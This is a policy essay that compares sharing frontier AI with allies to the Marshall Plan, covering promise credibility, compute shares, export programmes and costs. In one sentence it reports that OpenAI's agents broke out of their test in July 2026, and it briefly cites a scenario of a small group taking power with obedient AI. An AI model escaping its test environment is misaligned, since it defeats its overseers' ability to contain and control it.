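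None of this amounts to an alliance. The Commerce Department announced its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened to retaliate. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

If the shared fear of accidents does grow, it may not produce a coalition like the Marshall Plan's. Fear of the Soviet Union united the United States and its partners against an outside state, whereas fear of accidents would unite the leader with its main rival. Partners might then worry that the two were making decisions without them. A leader that made peace with its rival would also have less need for strong partners.

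MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) is more hopeful that rivals can cooperate. MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, points to enemies that joined forces against a greater danger, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or Britain and the Soviet Union against Hitler. It concedes that the danger from AI is not yet clear and is not external in the way that a hostile state is, but expects the danger to become clearer. It also accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. The Western alliance with the Soviet Union broke up soon after Germany's defeat, and the Marshall Plan was partly a response to that.

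Summits and declarations are weak evidence of a common fear, since they cost the participants little. Better evidence would be a government giving something up:

- *Reporting embarrassing incidents.* Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working channel would need laws in both countries requiring companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for notifying the other side, and probably technical staff. A government that promptly reported an accident at one of its own companies would show that it feared accidents more than embarrassment.
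- *Partners acting without a threat.* If Estmark restricted the resale of chips because its own officials considered the rival dangerous, the leader would not need to send a letter.
- *The leader protecting its partners' access.* In 1948 American officials wanted Western Europe to be strong. A leader that felt the same about its partners would consult them before restricting a defensive model, and would restore their access along with that of its own agencies, which the United States did not do in June 2026.
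- *Partners inviting the leader in.* Lundestad's Europeans wanted Americans on their soil. The equivalent would be a partner asking the leader's experts to work inside its hospitals and power companies.

The record on invitations is mixed so far. The EU has pressed hard for access to Mythos, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in July that the EU's "one clear line" in its technology talks with the Americans was that its own laws were not up for negotiation.

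## The power gap and promises to keep sharing

A partner that shares the leader's fears still has to consider whether the leader will want its help in ten years. Western Europe could expect to matter to the United States for a long time because its economy was already large in 1950 and was catching up. A leader in AI may instead pull further ahead each year, which could leave it with less and less to lose by breaking its promises.

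### Output in 1950 and computing power today

In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output in 1950 was only 4% above Western Europe's, measured in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices.

| | US output ($ billion) | Western European output ($ billion) | US output relative to Western Europe's | Output per head in 12 Western European countries (US = 100) |
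|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1,456 | 1,396 | 1.04 | 52 |
| 1973 | 3,537 | 4,096 | 0.86 | 73 |
| 2001 | 7,966 | 7,550 | 1.06 | 72 |

Maddison's Western Europe includes Spain, Finland and East Germany, which received no Marshall aid, and leaves out Turkey, which did, so the recipients together produced perhaps a tenth less than the United States. They were much poorer per person, since Western Europe had twice as many people as the United States. These estimates depend on the method used to compare prices across countries and decades. Jutta Bolt tested several methods and concluded that Maddison's 1990 benchmark was probably the best compromise for historical work.

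By 1973 Western Europe was producing 16% more than the United States. Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, attributes this to the Europeans taking a one-off chance to catch up with the leading country. Germany's output per head rose from 41% to 72% of the American level and Italy's from 37% to 64%, while Britain's barely moved, from 72% to 73%.

The gap in AI computing power is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, so the United States would have four times as much as its partners combined even if every country except China joined the scheme. American companies also own some of the machines in that 18%. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025,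 up from 63% in early 2024.

The figures for China are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that smuggled chips may supply a third of China's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds. This uncertainty affects estimates of how strong the leader's rival is, but not of how far behind the leader's partners are.

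The shares for models are even more lopsided, because the United States has produced every frontier model since 2023. In August 2026 the writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

However, computing power is only one input, and the United States' share of world output is no larger than it was in 1950. It was 27% then, by Maddison's figures, and is roughly a quarter now. The gap in computing power will matter as much as the 1950 gap in output did only if AI comes to drive most economic growth and military strength.

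### Why the direction matters more than the size

Suppose the leader's economy grows at a rate g_L each year and its partners' economies at g_P. After t years, the leader's output relative to theirs has been multiplied by:

((1 + g_L) / (1 + g_P))^t

Between 1950 and 1973, American output grew by 3.9% a year and Western Europe's by 4.8%. Over those 23 years, the difference multiplied the ratio of American to Western European output by 0.83, reducing it from 1.04 to 0.86. Western Europe gradually became a more economically important ally in the years after the Marshall Plan.

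Suppose AI lifts the leader's growth to 20% a year while its partners grow at 5%. After ten years, the ratio of the leader's output to theirs would be 3.8 times as high as at the start. If the two sides started level, the leader would end with almost four-fifths of their combined output. The partners would still be 63% richer than when they began, so a government that cared only about living standards might be delighted, but one that cared about its bargaining position would not be.

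These rates are far outside normal experience. If one economy grows by 4% a year and another by 2%, the ratio between them rises by only a fifth in ten years. Even Japan, whose economy grew by 9.3% a year between 1950 and 1973, raised its output relative to America's by only about two-thirds per decade. Japan was also copying existing methods, whereas a leader has to invent new ones.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

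*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a leading country might break with that experience. Tom Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. He asks whether economic growth alone could give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson calls the work speculative.

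The argument assumes AI that can do almost all mental work and, with robots, almost all physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise. Davidson models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the country's initial output and k is a constant. Under this equation, a larger economy also grows faster.

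If one country starts with an output of 4 and another with 2, and k is 0.01, they begin by growing at 4% and 2% a year. After 20 years the larger economy has reached 20 and the smaller one 3.3, so a lead of two to one has become six to one. Four years later it is 26 to one. Soon after that, the equation gives an infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. Davidson concludes that a country would first need more than half of world output, and could then do without trades that helped the others keep up. The United States produces about a quarter, but he thinks it might pass half through AI, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to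 everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be roughly the 70% he suggests.

Maddison's figures weaken this precedent. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, but only over the whole period from 1500 to 1870. In the 170 years after 1700, it only tripled, from 2.9% to 9%. Tripling the American ratio gives exactly half of world output, which is the borderline.

Davidson's own main doubt is that followers can copy technology without paying to invent it. American AI companies would also want to sell to German manufacturers, who have the factories and workers, so many of the new machines would be built in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. He thinks a single country is unlikely to make that effort unless a small group seizes power there. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its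 allies, who already produce over half of world output, would together try to outgrow authoritarian states.

Estmark might then be on the winning side, but Davidson warns that such a coalition could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal players can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He suggests that a shared ideology could hold the winners together. Estmark would have to rely on that ideology after its partners had stopped needing its help.

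Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. His 2021 report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, notes that output per head in the most advanced countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. It concludes that growth of 30% a year is plausible this century but far from certain, because research might keep getting harder and a few tasks that machines can't do might hold back everything else.

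A partner that expects its help to become less valuable to the leader has reason to worry, even if it doesn't believe in the extreme case.

### A promise that gets harder to keep

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when a deal would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that a rising state can't convincingly promise not to take advantage of a weaker one once it becomes strong, so the weaker state may prefer to fight early. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power explain many such failures to reach a deal. Estmark is not going to attack its ally, but it can turn down the deal, build its own AI or go to the leader's rival.

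A small model shows when the leader would keep its word. Sharing costs the leader c each year, and the partners' cooperation is worth b to it each year. If the leader stops sharing, it saves c at once and still gets b that year, but the partners stop cooperating from the next year on. The leader values a gain next year at δ (delta) times the same gain this year, where δ is between 0 and 1.

A steady gain of b − c a year is worth (b − c) / (1 − δ) today. Breaking the promise is worth b, received once. The leader therefore does at least as well by keeping its promise only if (b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to:

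c ≤ δb

Suppose c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and b starts at 2 in the year of signing (year 0) and falls by 20% a year as the leader needs its partners less. Suppose also that each year the leader assumes b will stay at its current level.

| Year | Value of cooperation (b) | δb | Does the leader keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.44 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.15 | Yes |
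| 3 | 1.02 | 0.92 | No |

In year 3 cooperation is still worth slightly more than it costs, but the leader gains more by taking one last year of it without sharing. A leader that foresaw the decline would stop sooner, in year 2, because it would compare the cost of sharing with what cooperation would be worth the following year.

Estmark can work this out too. If it expects the leader to stop sharing in year 2, it has no reason to cooperate that year. But then the leader gains nothing in year 2 by sharing in year 1, so it will stop in year 1. Estmark therefore shouldn't sign at all, even though both sides would have gained from the first two years.

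Real governments don't know when a promise will fail, which makes the deal less likely to unravel completely. What Estmark gives up also matters. If the leader breaks its promise, Estmark can relax its chip controls within a week, but it can't rebuild a research team that fast. A partner that trusts the leader only for the next year or two can sensibly accept a deal that requires chip controls and refuse one that requires disbanding its research team.

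The weakest assumption in the example is that c stays at 1. If running the shared model became 20% cheaper every year, c would fall as fast as b, and the leader would never have a reason to stop. A very rich leader might also hardly notice the expense. But the cost of sharing includes whatever else the leader could do with the same chips, and that could rise if AI became more useful and chips stayed scarce. Nobody knows whether the cost of sharing or the value of cooperation would fall faster.

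The Marshall Plan put much less strain on American promises, because Europeans had to rely on them for only four years.

### Penalties and a decisive advantage

Proponents of strategic sharing know that credibility is a problem and suggest several ways to improve it. The leader could build a record of honouring smaller promises, sign a treaty, accept international inspectors, or proceed in small steps that either side can reverse. It could also give a third party something valuable to hold, which the leader would lose if it broke the agreement.

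Suppose the deposit consists of bonds, and the leader collects the interest for as long as it keeps its promise. In the worst case, the partners' cooperation has become worthless, and the leader pays 1 a year for nothing. With δ at 0.9, paying 1 a year forever is equivalent to paying 10 today. If the leader would lose the bonds a year after breaking its promise, they must be worth at least 11.1, or about 11 years' sharing costs, to make it continue. A deposit of that size would fully replace the partners' usefulness as a reason to keep sharing.

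However, the bonds only work if somebody can keep them from the leader. The same proponents concede that the usual ways of making promises credible may eventually stop working, because very advanced AI could let a leader break any agreement without consequences. If other governments expect this, they may reject deals they would otherwise want, a problem the proponents leave unsolved.

A leader's track record has a similar weakness. If the leader kept its promises while it needed its partners, the record doesn't show how it will behave once it no longer needs them. The record is stronger evidence if the leader has sometimes kept a promise that had become inconvenient.

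### The partners' hold on chipmaking

The United States designs most of the leading AI chips but doesn't make them alone. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC supplies two of the three critical chip components that Epoch AI tracks: the processor wafers and the advanced packaging that joins the parts together. South Korean companies are strong in the third, a special kind of fast memory. TSMC in turn needs ASML's lithography machines.

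This dependence is growing. American purchases of advanced AI-related goods have tripled since 2023, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Moving production home would be slow because Taiwan's industry has more than 300 companies and covers every stage from design to testing, as the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes. Davidson likewise imagines the United States having to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it could produce more chips.

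In the model, a supplier the leader can't replace keeps b, the yearly value of cooperation to the leader, from falling below a certain level. With c at 1 and δ at 0.9, b has to be at least 1.11 for the leader to keep its promise. If access to chips alone kept b at 1.2, the leader would keep its promise indefinitely.

A refusal to supply chips would also hurt the leader quickly. It would keep its existing chips, but Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, chips added in the past year make up about 70% of capacity, so a leader cut off from new ones would soon have far less than it had planned for.

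The suppliers depend on the leader too. TSMC uses equipment from the United States and its allies, which is why the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places it within the American sphere of influence. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence against China, so it's hard to imagine Taiwan stopping shipments because the United States had broken a promise to Estmark.

Estmark makes cars, so it would benefit from the suppliers' leverage only if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were willing to use it on behalf of partners with nothing similar to offer. Leicht expects the leader to deal with such countries one at a time. For example, Washington could offer Britain large investments in data centres and an exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. He recommends that members of any coalition commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure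 in advance, in a form they can't take back if they leave.

Leicht is also sceptical that economic dependence restrains the current administration at all. He may be generalising too much from the June shutdown, which did little to reduce the United States' supply of chips or equipment. A threat to ASML's deliveries would be a far more serious test. But if the threat worked, the leader would learn to build its own machines, and the leverage would shrink over the following years.

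### Copying the leader

If technology spreads quickly, the leader may never get far enough ahead to do without its partners. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading models, which is some evidence for this. Davidson adds that customers can use a model's answers to train their own models, and that OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power.

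An anonymous reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that this could change once AI systems do the research. Fewer people would know the important secrets, and spies would have nobody to recruit. The reader thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. That seems too confident after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July 2026, because a company that can't contain its agents may also struggle to protect its secrets.

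History is only partly encouraging for partners. Western Europe and Japan caught up quickly after 1950, but many countries didn't. Maddison finds that output per head fell slightly between 1973 and 1998 across 168 economies in Africa, Latin America, the former Soviet bloc and parts of Asia. The Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali, but according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, the country's output per head went from about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 to about one twenty-fifth today.

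In Maddison's account, a lagging country can grow quickly only if it has the skills, capital and institutions to use other people's technology. Estmark has engineers, hospitals and factories, so it is better placed than most, but it also needs computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. Even so, it projects that Europe's share of the world's computing power will end up below the roughly 11% it assumes for countries outside Europe, the United States and China. Copying could keep Estmark's models reasonably good while the leader runs many more models.

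### Laws in the leader's country

Unlike most other safeguards, a law that guaranteed partners' access wouldn't depend on the partners' strength. American courts and voters could hold a president to it even if Estmark no longer mattered to the economy. Companies that earned money from foreign customers would also have a reason to defend it.

The American atomic partnership with Britain shows why a law is better than a leader's promise. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war. Members of Congress didn't know about the agreement when they outlawed much of that cooperation in the McMahon Act two years later. By then Roosevelt was dead, the war was over and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

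Congress can repeal any guarantee it passes. To be useful, a guarantee would also have to limit officials' existing discretion over exports, for example by requiring notice and a hearing before any cut-off. Leicht considers Congress too paralysed to restrain the president on AI. And no statute would help in Davidson's scenario, in which a small group uses obedient AI systems to take power.

### Handing things over at the start

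If the leader delivered all the chips under offer (c) on the day of signing, Estmark would not need to trust a promise about them, because the leader could not save money by breaking its word later.

Estmark, however, could then take the chips and restart its frontier programme. The two sides could reduce this risk by trading in stages. The leader might ship a quarter of the chips, wait for Estmark to shut down a quarter of its project, and then send the next quarter. Neither would be more than one stage ahead, so a breach would do the other only limited harm. This works best for concessions that can be divided, but Estmark's research team might become useless long before its last quarter had been disbanded.

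A single transfer also becomes less important as AI capacity grows elsewhere. Suppose Estmark received 1% of the world's AI computing power, a very generous gift, and added nothing to it. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, Estmark's share would be less than a hundredth of one per cent after four years. The chips would still run its hospitals' software, but they would give Estmark almost no influence over the leader. A stake in the leader's AI companies would keep pace much better, as long as the leader continued to respect the rights of foreign owners.

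## Why the leader gives and who pays

A leader has more reason to keep sharing if it gains when its partners prosper. In 1948 the United States wanted Western Europe as a customer and a military ally, and a poor Europe would have been little use as either. It is less clear that an AI leader would gain from Estmark's prosperity. Private companies also own most of what it would be sharing.

### The dollar gap

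In 1947 the United States sold more than twice as much to other countries as it bought from them. Other countries therefore earned far fewer dollars than they needed to pay for American goods, a shortage known as the dollar gap.

Trading more within Europe did not bring in dollars. A British mill needed dollars to buy American cotton. If it sold the cloth in Denmark, it earned Danish kroner, which it could not freely exchange for dollars. Pounds were little better. In July 1947, as a condition of an American loan, Britain began to let foreigners swap the pounds they earned in trade for dollars. So many foreigners did this that Britain ended the exchanges after five weeks.

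Without aid, Europe would have had to cut its American imports to what it could pay for. Mills short of cotton would then have made less cloth to export, and Europe would have earned even fewer dollars. More loans would only have postponed the problem, because Europe would have had to repay them in dollars. Grants let Europe keep importing until its factories had recovered.

American farmers and manufacturers would have lost sales if Europe had stopped buying. Marshall told his Harvard audience that the consequences for the American economy "should be apparent to all". But Washington also pressed Europeans to trade more with one another, even while they kept barriers against American goods. This counts against some critics' view that the plan was mainly export promotion.

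American officials also cared about who controlled Europe's factories. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's planning staff, counted five regions that could produce modern weapons in quantity: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley, the Soviet Union and Japan. The Soviet Union held only one, and Kennan wanted to keep it that way. A recovered Western Europe could also equip some of its own soldiers, which would save the United States money. Europeans were useful to Americans, both as customers and as allies, because of what they could produce.

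### If machines did most of the work

An AI leader might have less need for other people's production. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, mainly through taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that could do nearly all work would remove the first reason. A government could live on taxes from AI companies and would get no return from paying for schools.

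Drago and Laine base this on countries that live off oil or minerals. Many of these countries' governments neglect their people, but outcomes vary a lot. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar income per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea still had 109 infant deaths per 1,000 in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, explain such differences by how much rulers feared for their own survival, since a credible threat of revolt gave them a reason to spend on welfare.

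The argument about governments and their own citizens can be extended to foreign partners. The United States helped Europe because European workers would make things, buy things and equip armies. If the leader's machines could design cars and discover drugs more cheaply than Estmark's engineers, the leader would gain little from those engineers. Estmark's people might also earn less, and so buy less from the leader. Both changes would make the partners' cooperation worth less each year, which would weaken the leader's reason to keep its promises.

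Foreign partners are worse placed than citizens because they can't vote. Norway avoided the usual fate of oil states because it was already a stable democracy with a capable bureaucracy when it found oil. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per Norwegian. Estmark has no claim on a fund like that.

Norway, however, gives about 1% of its national income in foreign aid each year, much of it to countries that it needs very little from. This suggests that a rich democracy may give without expecting much back. But most such aid goes to countries that are very poor or at war, and Estmark is neither.

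Partners can threaten to turn to the leader's rival, which is a better equivalent of the threat that worked in Oman. Even if machines did nearly all the work, the leader might help Estmark to keep it from siding with China, but that help might stop if the rivalry ended. All of this assumes AI that can replace almost every worker, which nobody has built yet.

### What the leader still needs from abroad

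For now, AI companies need foreign customers, energy, components and sites for data centres. Drago and Laine themselves expect land, energy, computing power and factories to stay valuable after most human work has lost its value.

Foreign customers already matter a great deal to AI exporters. India was OpenAI's second-largest market in early 2025. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could use its size to demand better terms for itself and for poorer countries. In November 2026 the American government agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Leicht argues that cutting off foreign customers altogether would ruin the exporting companies' finances and their country's credibility for a long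 time.

The leader also needs materials. By July 2026 the United States had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The next month the State Department launched a programme, linked to Pax Silica, to speed up trade in AI-related materials with its allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

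These needs give partners something to bargain with, but only some give the leader a reason to want its partners to prosper. A company can buy cobalt from a country whose people stay poor. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals, by the estimate Drago and Laine use, but 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A data centre needs land, electricity and a fairly small staff, so a leader could rent sites in a country without caring much about its schools.

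Selling AI is closer to the situation in 1948, because sellers need customers with money. Estmark's car makers will pay for a good AI model as long as people buy their cars, so the leader's AI companies would gain from Estmark's growth, much as American manufacturers gained from Europe's.

The leader's government would gain much less in direct revenue. Suppose $2 billion a year in aid leads Estmark to buy an extra $1 billion of AI from the leader's companies, which keep 30% as profit and pay tax on it at 21%. The government collects $63 million, about 3% of what it spent. American taxpayers were in a similar position in 1948, and Congress funded the Marshall Plan because it expected wider benefits, including a safer Europe. An AI leader would also have to persuade its legislature that wider benefits justified the spending.

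### From grants to sales

Marshall aid was public money, mostly given as grants. The American government could likewise pay an AI company for Estmark's access. So far it has mostly helped AI companies find customers who pay for their own access.

Wiaterek and Snoeij list private ownership among the obstacles to sharing AI more widely, because companies see poorer countries as less profitable and their regulations as risky. Security controls, the lack of agreed rules and poor infrastructure are also obstacles.

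The main American scheme is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. The International Trade Administration, which runs it within the Commerce Department, says the aims are to expand American exports, support well-paid American jobs and have the world's AI infrastructure run on American technology. It is now called the American SI Exports Program, because Trump told the federal government in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

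Under the rules published in the Federal Register (2026), a group of companies, called a consortium, must offer foreign buyers a full-stack package covering five layers:

1. chips, servers, cloud services and other hardware;
2. systems for preparing data;
3. AI models;
4. security;
5. applications, for example in health care or farming.

The hardware should normally be at least 51% American by value. Americans must also own and control at least 51% of any company that owns a model in the package, with some flexibility for open-weight models. Companies from countries of concern, including China, can't take part.

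The department received 78 applications by the end of June 2026, three times as many as officials expected. In November it chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. American diplomats will show foreign buyers a "menu" of the packages, and sales from the menu get faster export reviews (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Commerce also set 30 November as the opening date for a second route that lets companies apply for support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

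Foreign buyers have to pay for these packages. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a government agency, helps foreigners buy American goods by offering loans, loan guarantees and insurance. In May 2026, it announced "potentially billions in financing" for AI exports (*EXIM Launches ExportAI Initiative to Strengthen American Leadership in AI*), but it still requires a "reasonable assurance of repayment" for each deal.

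If Estmark borrowed $2 billion for a package at 5% interest over ten years, it would repay about $259 million a year, or $2.6 billion in total. Those repayments would leave the country, whereas the pounds that Ford's British company paid for its machine tools stayed in Britain.

Asking for repayment is more reasonable now than in 1948, because Estmark already earns foreign currency by exporting cars. Many of the leader's likely partners could buy American AI without aid. They mostly lack permission to import the best chips and models, and assurance that it will last.

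A programme of this kind may also change very little. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the Trump administration should use the programme to pursue foreign-policy goals, not just to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If Microsoft was already going to build a data centre in Estmark, a government label on the deal gives Estmark nothing new, and Washington can hardly expect a concession in return.

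### Customers or partners?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defends the programme as a way for other countries to gain control over their AI. "Real AI sovereignty", he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), means "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. He argued that a government should adopt the best available technology now, while its own companies work on alternatives, because waiting until it can build everything itself would leave the country behind.

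Parts of the programme fit this claim. A partner can build services on American chips, cloud computing and models while keeping its sensitive data at home, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. A new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer agency, would send people to help with deployment, much like the Marshall Plan's technical assistance. MeriTalk's *Trump administration ties AI exports, standards, financing to new global strategies* also mentions a new World Bank fund.

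The most relevant part is the National Champions Initiative, which is meant to bring partners' leading AI companies into packages for their own countries. Under it, an Estmark company might supply the model for Estmark's hospitals while American companies supplied the chips. (In November 2026 some newspapers, including the Hindustan Times, used "national champions" for the American companies in the programme instead.)

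Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) had already criticised the plan from which the programme came. It argued that full-stack packages would tie other countries to American technology, much as Microsoft Office has done, and that the plan treated the rest of the world mainly as a market for either the United States or China to supply. It did see an opening in the plan's support for American open-source models, which countries such as Britain could use to build their own products.

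The criticism came seven months before Kratsios announced the National Champions Initiative, so it doesn't address that answer. But the rules published that April make the answer weak. The Commerce Department will let a foreign company supply the model, or the largest share of the hardware, only in exceptional cases and only if the department decides that this serves the American national interest. Even then, the company can do so only in packages for its home country.

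An Estmark company could therefore serve Estmark's hospitals under the programme, but it could not become the main model supplier in a package for Norway. It could still sell to Norway, but without American government support. Under the Marshall Plan, by contrast, the United States encouraged European manufacturers to sell throughout Europe.

Kratsios's word "owning" also needs qualifying, because a partner that owns American chips still depends on the United States for replacements and newer models. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, calls this "ownership-with-conditions".

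Chatham House's description seems to fit the programme better than Kratsios's does, but the programme may still be a good deal for Estmark. Leicht, who wants middle powers to import frontier AI, recommends long-term agreements between governments and developers in which the importer pays for data centres and gets guaranteed access to models. He also recommends that importers sign with several suppliers and keep a weaker model available among close allies as a fallback. A customer can negotiate good terms like these, but if Estmark paid full price, Washington would have less claim to a political favour in return.

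### How large an AI Marshall Plan would be

The Marshall Plan's $13 billion was about 5% of American output in 1948, which was roughly $275 billion. American output is now around $31 trillion a year. A programme of the same relative size, spread over four years, would cost:

0.05 × $31 trillion ÷ 4 ≈ $390 billion a year

That is several times what the best-known AI companies take in. OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year in late September 2026, according to the Axios report *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Anthropic's was running at more than $65 billion a year at the end of July, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Both figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They are also run rates, which project recent sales over a whole year, so neither company has necessarily earned that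 much in any twelve months.

The two companies' revenue run rates total about $135 billion, roughly a third of the $390 billion. A government could share far less than this revenue, because the companies have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. If they kept 20% as profit, an invented figure, and paid 21% tax on it, the government would receive about $5.7 billion a year. That would cover offer (a) for two countries like Estmark.

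To raise $390 billion a year at those rates, AI companies would need about $9 trillion in revenue, equal to 30% of current American output. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out chip makers and cloud companies, which also profit from AI and pay tax. Even so, taxes on today's AI industry could pay for only a small fraction of a new Marshall Plan.

EXIM could lend more than that industry pays in tax, because it has over $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. But that figure is a limit on total lending, while a Marshall-sized programme would give away $1.55 trillion over four years, about 15 times as much.

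### Paying for it

Congress paid for the Marshall Plan out of the general budget, without waiting for a new industry to become rich, and it could do so again. A grant of $390 billion a year would be a little over a twentieth of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government now spends annually. Congress shows no sign of wanting to spend that much, and in 2025 the administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had run most American foreign aid.

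AI profits can fund the sharing only if they grow to many times today's level. Fast revenue growth is not enough if AI companies spend that revenue on chips as quickly as it comes in.

The government then needs a right to some of those profits, through taxes or a stake in the companies. It could also rely on companies' own promises, such as the windfall clause Wiaterek and Snoeij mention, in which a company commits to sharing any extraordinarily large profits. OpenAI's record is a reason for caution about such promises. The company originally capped its investors' returns so that profits above the cap would benefit the world, and it later removed the cap, though a nonprofit foundation kept a large stake. A tax is harder for a company to escape, but Congress would still have to vote to spend the money abroad.

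Money alone would not give Estmark's hospitals more AI if chips stayed scarce. Leicht points out that nobody can stockpile AI services, and that an exporter might switch its computing power to training new models or serving users at home. In 1948 the United States could send Europe wheat from a good harvest. A government giving away AI would need enough spare computing power to serve Estmark's hospitals. Otherwise, it would be bidding against paying customers for every hour the hospitals used.

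## Lessons of the Marshall Plan that still apply

Governments are unlikely to share AI on the scale of the Marshall Plan soon, but a much smaller scheme could still borrow from how the Americans and Europeans ran the plan. The lessons concern how the aid ended, who planned it, how the United States treated competition from the countries it helped, what made the United States keep its promises, and what it asked for in return.

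### A finish line the partner can reach alone

From the start, the recipients of Marshall aid aimed to raise industrial output to 30% above its 1938 level and farm output to 15% above. By the end of 1951, industrial output was 35% above the 1938 level according to the Congressional Research Service (the Marshall Foundation gives 41%), but farm output was only 11% above. Western Europe's population had grown by 25 million, so the region still could not feed itself. Steel makers produced 60 million tons a year, above their target of 55 million, but coal mines missed theirs.

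The Americans also made clear from the start that the aid would shrink every year. Congress appropriated about $5.1 billion for the first 15 months, $3.6 billion for the next year and $2.2 billion for the year after. Countries that recovered early left the programme before it ended. Aid to Britain stopped in December 1950, and Ireland, Sweden and Portugal left in the following months. A finance minister who knew that next year's grant would be smaller had good reason to spend this year's on something that would earn dollars.

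An AI leader could do the same by paying for chips that Estmark owns, staff who can run them, and a public body that can test foreign models. Chatham House recommends that even a country that relies on a superpower's AI keep enough experts at home to integrate, monitor and evaluate it. The target could be to pass a yearly drill in which the leader switches off its service for a week and Estmark's hospitals and power grid keep working with models and machines that Estmark controls.

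Suppose this backup system costs $500 million a year. The leader pays 80% in the first year, then 60%, 40% and 20%, for a total of $1 billion. Estmark's share rises from $100 million to $400 million over the four years, so the end of the aid adds only $100 million to its yearly bill. Under offer (b), Estmark would go in a single day from paying nothing to either paying full price or losing the model.

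Output in 1938 was a fixed benchmark, but the AI frontier keeps moving. If Estmark aimed to stay within six months of the leader's best model, the cost might rise every year and the aid might never end. A list of tasks that Estmark must be able to do alone would be a better target, because Estmark could finish it.

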